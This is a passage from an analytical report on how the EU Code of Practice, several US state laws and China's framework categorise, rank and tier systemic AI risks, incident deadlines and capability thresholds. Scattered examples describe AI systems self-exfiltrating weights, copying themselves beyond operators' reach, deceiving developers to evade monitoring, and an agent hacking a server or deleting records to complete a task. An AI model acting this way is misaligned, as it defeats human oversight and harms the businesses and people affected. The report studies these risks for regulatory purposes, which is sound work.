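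Large-scale discrimination is a good test of the open track. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that recruitment companies across the EU will use to screen job applicants. The risk clearly belongs on the initial list because non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. The provider would then review research on bias in similar models and any complaints or incidents.

Discrimination also seems to qualify at first. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" as a propensity, and its sources of risk include the number of users and capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. The risk grows with the model's reach, and it could compound if different products built on one model turn the same person down for a job, a loan and a flat. Lost jobs are an economic harm, so discrimination would meet the clause on market impact even if that clause is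 read narrowly. The bias would also spread across the value chain, as in the example from Hacker and colleagues.

The remaining requirement is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues find an intermediate reading in the law, under which a new model must raise the level of risk significantly above that of less advanced models. If older models sort CVs with the same bias as the new one, discrimination fails this test, even if it harms millions of people.

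It could pass if the new model's abilities change how companies use it. If a model can read a candidate's whole history, conduct the interview and make the decision, companies may stop checking its work, and a bias that a recruiter might have caught would go uncorrected. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made a similar argument about public services in *EU AI Act* (2024). It pointed to systems marketed as able to summarise a person's history and legal situation well enough to assign unemployment benefits. A careful provider could reach either answer for the recruitment model.

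The provider also has a reason to leave discrimination off its list. CSET explains that a provider must repeat the process until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk across all identified risks, so every additional risk is another possible obstacle to release. The AI Office can counter this by communicating evidence of discrimination, which the provider must then take into account when it compiles its list. Where there is too little science for a complete assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle, under which providers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. For a model that employers are adopting quickly, this favours treating discrimination as a systemic risk.

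For every risk that reaches the final list on either track, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios of how the harm might come about. A scenario for the recruitment model might trace how a bias against foreign-sounding names passes from the training data into dozens of hiring products, so that applicants with those names get fewer interviews. The March 2025 draft required at least one scenario for each risk, with the pathway to harm and its sources. The final text requires only that the scenarios be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail.

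### From recital 110 to the final list

The Act starts from a broader list of risks than the Code's four categories. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health and safety, effects on democracy and security, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks identified by international approaches: intentional misuse and problems of control, CBRN, offensive cyber capabilities, the effects of interaction and tool use, self-replicating models, bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity. The recital includes bias and CBRN in the same list without indicating that either matters more.

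The drafters therefore had to choose which risks to include. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. *EU AI Act in Action*, by the law firm Akin Gump, lists six types of risk in the first draft, including discrimination and the automated use of AI for research and development. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that the draft allowed for risks in other areas, such as public health.

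| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Specified |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
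| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Example of another risk to consider | Example for the open track |

In December, automated AI research stopped being a separate category and became part of loss of control. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the original concern as unpredictable and fast development of models. The merger makes sense because such development is more a way of losing control than a harm in itself.

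The December draft is also the only one of the last three texts to set out practical criteria for selection. A risk had to be sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks, providers had to be able to assess it, and existing work had to show that at least parts of it could be measured. Such criteria exclude vague fears, but they also favour risks that large AI companies had already chosen to study. The drafters removed the criteria in March because they might change and depend on each signatory's circumstances, but the four remaining risks had all passed the earlier selection.

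Discrimination was the main risk dropped from the list in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the drafters narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. It emphasises that some of the risks they considered were serious, but says that other law deals with them better, namely the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

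After the first draft, the EU AI Office asked in its feedback survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), how the taxonomy should address child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. From December onwards, the drafters placed them among the other risks to consider and never gave them their own category.

Recital 110 and the December draft both mention lower barriers to entry for CBRN weapons, but neither has a separate test for greater impact. In March, the drafters added that test to the definition, along with accidents. Without the test, the definition might not have covered a model that was useful only to experts.

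The final Code, dated July, strengthened the open track. The March draft required a provider to select another risk only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it. The final Code requires every signatory to list possible risks and consider each one. The drafters also added public mental health and concentration of power to the example risks, reach-dependence to the risk characteristics, and infringement of fundamental rights to the listed capabilities. They did not restore discrimination to its former place, but these changes make it harder for a provider to ignore.

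CBRN also moved from second to first in the list, and loss of control moved from fourth to second. The order has no consequences under the Code, so it is not a ranking.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Critics think the list gives too much attention to extreme safety risks and too little to harms that are already common. Hugging Face made this criticism of the first draft in December 2024, when the list still included discrimination. The criticism seems to apply more strongly to the current list, which leaves discrimination out.

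The company objected to an "over-representation of remote and speculative risks". It cited recent work as evidence that CBRN risk remained remote, and it considered loss of control too poorly defined to guide anyone. It argued that persuasion depended so much on context that a provider could not meaningfully evaluate or mitigate it in the model alone. It thought the draft mostly missed unintentional harm from companies deploying immature products at enormous scale, such as AI-written code causing a global outage like the one that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

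Hugging Face also argued that agreement was easier to reach on the topics the drafters chose because large developers had already published safety policies on them. Smaller developers and outside groups, it said, then had to fight harder for their own concerns. The practical criteria in the December draft partly support this explanation, since they favored established methods of assessment. But large companies may have studied these risks because they are serious. Hugging Face also speaks for smaller and open-source developers, who would find compliance costly, and it based its view of CBRN on evidence from 2024, which is a weak basis for judging later models.

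The main defence of the list is the Act's definition of "systemic risk". In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say the core of that definition is the tie to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. If the purpose is to make a few companies control dangers that only their models create, a list of common harms would not serve it, however serious those harms are.

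The drafters' argument that other laws handle discrimination better is reasonable but incomplete. The Act's high-risk rules for CV-sorting software put the duties on a company that knows how employers use the product. But that company may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model, and every competitor that uses the same model has the same problem. The model's provider could fix the bias for all of them at once.

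Defenders can also point to the open track and to the definition of harmful manipulation, which mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. The Code therefore covers rights to some extent, but a provider must deal with manipulation in every assessment, whereas it deals with discrimination fully only after deciding that the risk is systemic.

These two defences work against each other. The more strictly the Act ties systemic risk to the frontier, the fewer rights-related harms can qualify under the open track, because older models can cause many of them too. The lead drafters urged the Commission to state that it would read the obligations as covering only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Under that policy, the recruitment model's discrimination would probably fall outside the obligations unless its provider found a clear increase over older models. The open track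 is a good answer to the critics only if "specific" is read fairly broadly.

The list could also change. The lead drafters recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A review could return discrimination to the list of specified risks if evidence showed that more capable models made it worse.

### Do the categories fit AI agents?

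An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, a company's software or other AI models. The Code regulates the model, not the finished agent, but its recitals say that risk assessment should include, as far as providers can reasonably foresee, the system around the model, the software it connects to and the computing power available when it runs. The glossary also counts a model given different tools as a version of the same model. A provider therefore can't assess only a chatbot without tools and ignore the version that operates a computer.

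Appendix 1.3 covers agents quite thoroughly as a source of risk, including their autonomy, long-term planning, computer use, control of physical systems, low level of human oversight, and collusion or failure to coordinate with other AI. But the Code has no separate category for "interaction and tool use", which recital 110 listed as a risk alongside CBRN and cyber offence.

Many harms fall into the same category whether a model gives advice or acts itself. Helping a criminal break into a power grid, for example, is cyber offence either way. Cases where nobody intends harm are harder to classify. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server because it needs a file to finish a legitimate task. The stated tests for cyber offence don't match this case well, because the agent hasn't lowered barriers to entry for a malicious actor. Loss of control matches it better, since the operator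 failed to direct the model reliably, even if switching it off would still have worked.

Ordinary mistakes fit the four categories worst. An agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete the records of thousands of businesses, then stop as soon as someone tells it to. This involves no weapon, attacker or manipulation, and arguably no loss of control. It could be a major accident or a threat to economic security under Appendix 1.1, but the provider would have to identify it as systemic through the open track. The specificity requirement would be easier to meet here than for discrimination, because a model that can't work autonomously for long periods has fewer chances to make such a mistake.

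The Code partly meets the objection from Hacker and colleagues about risks between models, because it lists interactions with other AI as a source of risk. But a provider has limited means of testing for failures between its model and agents that other companies have yet to build. The March 2025 draft said that certain models used in agentic systems might need an additional set of measures as the technology developed.

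## How laws and codes rank harms by severity

The EU Code of Practice does not rank its four specified risks, give any of them more weight than the others, or set an order for addressing them when a company is short of time. The same assessment steps apply to every identified risk, so a signatory must write scenarios, gather evidence and estimate probability and severity for harmful manipulation just as it does for CBRN risks.

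Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's text also lets signatories choose whether to express severity as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. Its examples include a label such as "moderate" or "critical", and a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. A provider could rank all four risks by expected loss if it put euro figures on them. Labels would not allow this, because "critical" manipulation and "critical" cyber offence might stand for very different amounts of harm.

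Measure 4.1 does seem to call for a comparison between categories of risk. A signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable and also whether "the overall systemic risk" is. To judge the total, it has to combine, say, a tiny chance of a pandemic with a larger chance of a manipulated election. The Code gives no method for this, so a signatory could declare the total acceptable whenever each risk is, even though four risks that each fall just short of the limit may be too much together. If anyone ranks the categories under the Code, it is probably the signatory when it makes this judgement.

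### Where the Code implies an order

The Code treats the specified risks more strictly than other risks. Every signatory must include them in its list of systemic risks and define measurable tiers for each. For any other systemic risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This stricter treatment gives the specified risks priority, but it is weak evidence that they are more severe, because the drafters accepted that some of the risks they left out were serious.

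The six contributing characteristics in Appendix 1 come closer to a scale of severity, since they include speed, cascading effects and irreversibility. Formally, they help a provider decide whether a risk is systemic, which is a separate step from estimating its severity. But Measure 3.4 requires the estimate to take into account what the provider learned in the earlier step, so the characteristics should affect the estimate too.

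A contagious pathogen has almost all of these characteristics. A few people could release it, it could spread faster than health services could respond, and nobody could undo the release. A toxic gas attack is also a CBRN risk and also fast, but it normally ends when the gas disperses. A cyberattack on hospitals can cascade from one system to the next, though engineers can usually restore the systems. Manipulation of voters may take months and depends heavily on how many people the model reaches, but an election is hard to rerun. For loss of control, which characteristics apply depends largely on whether a model could copy itself somewhere its operators cannot reach.

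On this reading, an engineered pandemic would rank near the top. However, the list would make a poor points system. Two of the characteristics, dependence on capability and dependence on reach, describe how a risk grows and indicate little about how much harm it does. The others come in degrees, and the Code gives no weights. The gap between a pathogen and a gas attack also suggests that severity can vary as much within a category as between categories.

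### Reporting deadlines: severity or urgency?

The nearest thing to an explicit order is in Commitment 9, on serious incidents. If a signatory's model led to one of the following, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed time:

- **Two days:** a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
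- **Ten days:** a person's death.
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. They also apply if the company only suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood". The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, but a full analysis of the causes can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

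The deadlines would make a strange ranking of severity. A data breach that hurts nobody has a shorter deadline than a death, and the deadline is the same for one death as for ten thousand. A chemical attack has no deadline of its own, so the provider would have ten days if people died and fifteen if they survived with serious injuries, unless the attack also disrupted infrastructure. Manipulation that infringed fundamental rights would come last. Reading the deadlines as a ranking of the four specified risks would also put cyber offence above CBRN, which nothing else in the Code supports.

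Urgency explains most of the list better. Attackers who have broken into one power company may also be inside another, and an early warning could protect it. Stolen weights can spread further every day. After a death, the victim can no longer be helped, and it may take some time to find out whether a chatbot contributed.

The drafters seem to have started from urgency when setting the deadlines, then taken severity into account in some places. The deadline for a death is five days shorter than for a serious injury, although a warning could be equally useful in both cases. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Irreversibility makes a disruption worse, but if anything it leaves less for a quick response to save.

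Commitment 9 explicitly requires a company to devote resources to an incident according to its severity and the model's degree of involvement. The level of detail in the report must also suit the severity. A company dealing with both a minor breach and a death might therefore have to report the breach first but put far more work into the death.

### Numeric floors in three US states

California, New York and Illinois instead put numbers in the law. California was first. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

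SB 53 regulates "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

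- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or without such oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model.

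New York adopted the same definition by amending its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original version concerned "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarises as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages. It covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, but legislators replaced this test with California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

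The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two severity thresholds, three routes to harm and three exclusions as SB 53. It also specifies that a loss of equity value doesn't count as property damage. A fall in share prices after an AI accident could easily exceed $1 billion, but that loss wouldn't make the accident catastrophic under the Act.

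Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definition with the same numbers and adds a duty to commission outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both the Illinois act and New York's amended act take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois does not require developers to publish a safety framework until January 2028.

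All three states cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's presumption. The example model from earlier, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would need more than five times as much training compute to fall under the states' rules. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The full set of duties applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

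The states' definitions have no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation. A developer can't argue that its model is mediocre for its size, and the law doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. Hacker and colleagues wanted a similar acknowledgment in the AI Act.

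### What the floors measure

The floors treat death and serious injury alike, and none of the three acts defines a serious injury. The floors also imply a dollar value per person, though legislators probably never thought of it as a price. If 50 people are equivalent to $1 billion in property damage, each counts for about $20 million. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the floor at more than 100 people and kept the same $1 billion, which implies half as much per person, or about $10 million.

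The three routes are narrower than the Code's specified risks. They omit manipulation, and the CBRN route concerns weapons, so it excludes the laboratory accidents that the Code includes. The biggest gap is in cyber offence. The Code covers a model that helps human attackers, but the state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If criminals use a model to write malware and then direct the attack themselves, the attack falls outside the definition regardless of how many people it hurts.

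The states are stricter than the EU about weapons advice that earlier or competing models already give. In the EU, a provider whose new model gives the same weapons advice as last year's could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. That argument fails in the states, which exempt public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. Advice that a user could otherwise get only from another company's chatbot is therefore not exempt.

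The floors specify how bad an outcome must be but give no figure for how likely it must be. They require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A large developer still has the difficult task of deciding which capabilities could lead to such an outcome. It may set several tiers of thresholds for this, though the statutes don't require more than one.

The states use a lower and more varied standard for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but also a loss of control that injures one person, and unauthorised access to model weights that leads to an injury. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

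California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report such an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White call a marked departure from California's law. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadlines depend on urgency, since only imminent danger shortens them.

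### Grading in China and South Korea

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 ranks all AI risks on a single scale, which neither the EU nor the US states have. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the scale's five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The framework is guidance and does not have the force of a statute. The government drafted it with research organisations and companies and released it on 15 September 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

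The levels are based on an AI system's application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. These criteria are good indications of how much harm the system could do, but they don't measure harm directly, as a casualty count would. In EU terms, they resemble the sources of risk in Appendix 1 more than the severity estimate in Measure 3.4.

The framework also covers a wider range of problems. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes three types of risk (inherent, application and derivative), with examples ranging from hallucinated outputs and carbon emissions to the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons. The variety of these risks makes a common scale more useful but also harder to apply. SESEC expects the grading principle to lead to new national and sector standards, which would have to specify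 how assessors use the three criteria to assign a level.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, grades AI mainly by use, with extra duties for high-impact AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. Separately, it imposes safety duties on systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree. Like the EU's scheme, the Act sets no minimum casualty count.

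| Regime | Models covered | Test of severity | Harms named | Incident report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; others by designation | None fixed; the provider estimates severity and sets tiers | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any other risk the provider finds systemic | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
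| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes; evasion of control | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
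| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| China, Framework 2.0 | AI in general | Five levels, by scenario, intelligence and scale | Inherent, application and derivative risks | Not part of the grading |

### One accident, several answers

Suppose that in 2028 someone tampers with a railway's signalling software and two trains collide. Nobody dies, but 60 people suffer serious injuries and the damage comes to $200 million. An AI model covered by every regime contributed materially to the incident.

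The damage is only a fifth of the states' property floor, but an accident has to meet only one of the two floors, and 60 people is above the floor of 50. The accident is therefore large enough in all three states. Whether it counts then depends on what the model did.

If an AI agent carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, the accident fits the second route. If the risk was also foreseeable, the accident counts as a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the developer must report it in all three states. If a criminal group planned the attack and directed each step while the model wrote the code, the accident fits none of the routes, even though the injuries are identical. A jailbreak probably wouldn't change this, because the third route requires the model itself to evade control, and in a jailbreak the user gets around the developer's safeguards.

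Under the Code, both versions count as cyber offence if the attack was large-scale and sophisticated. The provider would have five days to report a cyberattack, or two if the disruption to the railway was irreversible. That seems unlikely, because engineers can reinstall signalling software.

Now suppose there was no attack, and an engineer caused the collision by following a wrong answer from the model. The states' definition doesn't cover this. The Code's four specified risks don't either, so the provider would have to consider, on the open track, whether such errors are a systemic risk. The provider would still have to report the accident within 15 days, because people suffered serious harm to their health.

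Small changes in the numbers could also change the result under the state laws. If ten of the 60 injuries turned out to be minor, the remaining 50 would not be enough. Two separate collisions with 30 injured in each would not count unless a court treated them as a single incident. Under the earlier draft of SB 53 or the original RAISE bill, 60 injuries would have been too few.

China's framework would grade the railway system by its setting, capability and scale. Safety-critical software on a national network would presumably rank high, but the collision would not change its grade.

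### Floors against open standards

A numeric floor is attractive mainly because people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether an incident crossed it. A developer knows what kind of outcome its safety framework has to address, and it can use the same definition in three states. Mondaq reports that OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to align with all three laws. Under the Code, by contrast, two companies could reasonably grade the same risk differently, and the AI Office would have to argue with each separately.

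But much of this clarity comes only after an incident. Before release, a developer in California has to judge whether its model could foreseeably contribute to an incident with more than 50 victims. A provider under the Code faces nearly the same question and would need the same kinds of evidence.

The floors also leave out harms that involve no casualties or property damage. A model that helped a government manipulate an election, for example, could do lasting damage to a country. Discrimination in hiring spreads harm across thousands of people rather than causing it in "a single incident". Deaths can also fall below the floors if they happen gradually, such as when bad medical advice kills patients one at a time in different hospitals.

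The state laws set a minimum severity for the harms they regulate but make no distinctions above it, so they rank harms no more than the Code does. An accident with 51 serious injuries and a pandemic that kills millions both count as catastrophic, and the laws attach the same duties to the risk of either. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They depend on the severity of the violation, such as a missing report, and not on the size of the harm.

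The casualty and damage floor may also be hard to revise. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but this duty doesn't cover the casualty and damage figures. New York's and Illinois's agencies can propose changes to any part of their acts in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029.

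The open standard seems better for deciding which harms to assess, because any numerical threshold set in advance will miss some serious ones. Numbers would be more useful at the next stage, where a provider has to explain what it means by "critical". The Code already allows estimates in euros. If the AI Office asked every signatory to state roughly how many deaths, or how much damage, each severity label stands for, it could compare labels across companies, and to some extent across CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. Manipulation would need a different measure, perhaps the number of people affected and whether an election or court could remedy the harm.

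## How risk tiers work within each category

The Code doesn't compare its four specified risks with one another, so providers grade each risk within its own category, under three measures in the European Commission's text. Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the risk. Under Measure 4.1, the provider defines tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it has judged the risk acceptable.

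### Estimating the risk

The estimate must draw on the provider's scenarios, its test results and what it knows about serious incidents. How much the estimate reveals depends on the format the provider chooses.

A score is a single grade such as "moderate". A system card is the safety report that accompanies a model's release. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". These grades show that the estimate rose, but not by how much. Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

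A risk matrix rates probability and severity separately, for example as "unlikely" and "high impact". The ratings can also be numbers. If a company estimates the yearly chance of an attack at 1% to 2% and the damage at €1 billion to €5 billion, the expected loss is between €10 million and €100 million a year.

A probability distribution gives a chance for each level of damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance of €1 billion in damage and a 0.01% chance of €100 billion. Each adds €10 million to the expected loss, so a company that described only the likelier accident would leave out half of that loss. This makes the distribution the best format for weapons risks, where much of the expected harm may come from very rare events. It is also the hardest format to fill in honestly, because nobody has good data on such events.

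### Drawing the tiers

For each specified risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The provider may also base the tiers on other measures, such as the model's propensities or the risk estimate itself.

Tiers depend on a model's capabilities, so good safeguards don't move it into a lower tier. The provider considers safeguards later, when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A model can therefore reach a dangerous tier and still go on sale. The provider's Framework, its standing safety policy, must describe in general terms which protections each tier requires.

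Requiring an unreached tier prevents a company from using a scale that ends at its newest model's level. In its Framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, with the assumptions behind it.

The Code has no rule for converting the estimated probability and severity of harm into a tier. If the number of users doubles, the probability of harm may rise considerably while the model's capabilities, and so its tier, stay the same. The provider must still consider the whole analysis when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which partly makes up for the missing rule.

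### The margin and the decision

When the provider compares the model with its tiers, it must add a safety margin for three kinds of error and change:

- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
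- Safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the Code gives no figure.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that it soon will be, the provider must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision. The rule applies to development and use as well as sale, so a provider can't avoid it by using the model only internally.

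The margin matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on tasks related to biological weapons and sets three tiers.

| Tier | Starts at | What the model can do | Company's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | Explains published biology better than a textbook | Ordinary release |
| 2 | 60 | Helps someone with basic training make a known pathogen | Release with filters and identity checks |
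| 3 | 80 | Replaces a specialist in designing a new pathogen | No general release |

A new model scores 72 on the test, with a margin of error of 5 points, so its true score is probably between 67 and 77, which is entirely within Tier 2.

The company then sets a margin of 7 points. Four points allow for better elicitation, which outside experts have used to raise its earlier models' scores by up to that much. The other three allow for tools it plans to add after release. The same evidence can lead to different outcomes, depending on where the company adds the margin. If it adds the margin to the score itself, it gets 72 + 7 = 79, so the model stays in Tier 2 and is released. If it adds the margin to the top of the error band, it gets 77 + 7 = 84, so it must treat the model as Tier 3 and does not release it.

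Adding more test questions may not settle the matter. Four times as many would roughly halve the error band to 2.5 points, but the cautious total would still be 81.5. The company would do better to reduce the need for a margin by hiring the outside experts before release. If they raised the score only to 73, the company could drop the four points for elicitation, and the total would be 73 + 2.5 + 3 = 78.5, which is Tier 2. A large margin gives a company a good reason to test more thoroughly, provided that it can't simply choose a smaller one.

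Anthropic has faced such a case with a threshold for AI research and development, which depends on whether AI is making the company's progress twice as fast. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the later model Claude Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated calculations.

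Anthropic's system card concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace. thezvi objects that nobody can rule out a factor of 2 from these numbers. He concedes that METR's related estimate of about 1.9 was for a different internal model, though one of similar ability. His objection holds if the threshold includes a margin, as the Code requires, because the top of the interval is well above 2 even without one.

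According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1, the day after the release, that it had met the threshold. Companies file an S-1 before selling shares to the public in the United States. The threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects the acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expected from future models.

### The shortcut for similar models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, called the safe reference model, which must meet three conditions. The reference model must have been through the full process, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must know its design, capabilities and safeguards well. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

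The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. The provider must not foresee the harm coming about in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and must have no known difference that could materially increase the risk. The provider can disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.

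A provider whose model qualifies doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish summaries of the model's report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

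The comparison is separate for each risk, which is sensible. OpenAI applied similar reasoning under its own rules to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life sciences research. It ran new tests of the model's biological capabilities, but relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for the risk of AI improving itself, because the extra training data on biology was unrelated to that risk.

The shortcut has two weak points. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been through the Code's process. Also, if each new model became the reference for the next, negligible gains could add up to a significant one. The provider must allow a wide safety margin in these comparisons, but a margin for each step doesn't limit the total unless someone also compares the newest model with the first.

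### Tiers for chemical and biological weapons

The large developers had their own tiers before the Code required them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

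*CB Threat Models* reproduces the CB-1 definition, which describes significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For CB-2, MCNAIR's reviewers describe a well-resourced team that uses the model in place of extremely specialised experts. The table gives OpenAI's definitions as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| Tier | Actor | Kind of help | Harm |
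| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help beyond the tools they already had | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
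| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | A substitute for rare, world-leading expertise | Novel weapons |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Enabling the development of a new threat, or carrying out the whole production cycle with connected equipment | Highly dangerous novel threats; for full automation, also known regulated agents |

CB-1 and High are similar because both concern people who could not otherwise make a known weapon. They match the Code's test of lower barriers to entry, while CB-2 and most of Critical match its other test, greater impact. Google DeepMind's level is harder to place because it depends on the company's own scenarios and on expected harm. In principle, many small attacks or a single large one could meet it.

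A model can also qualify as Critical at OpenAI without meeting Anthropic's threshold for CB-2. If a model could run a laboratory without human help and produce a known, regulated pathogen, OpenAI would rate it Critical even though the pathogen isn't new, while Anthropic could still place it in CB-1. One company's tier is therefore a poor guide to the tier its competitor would assign.

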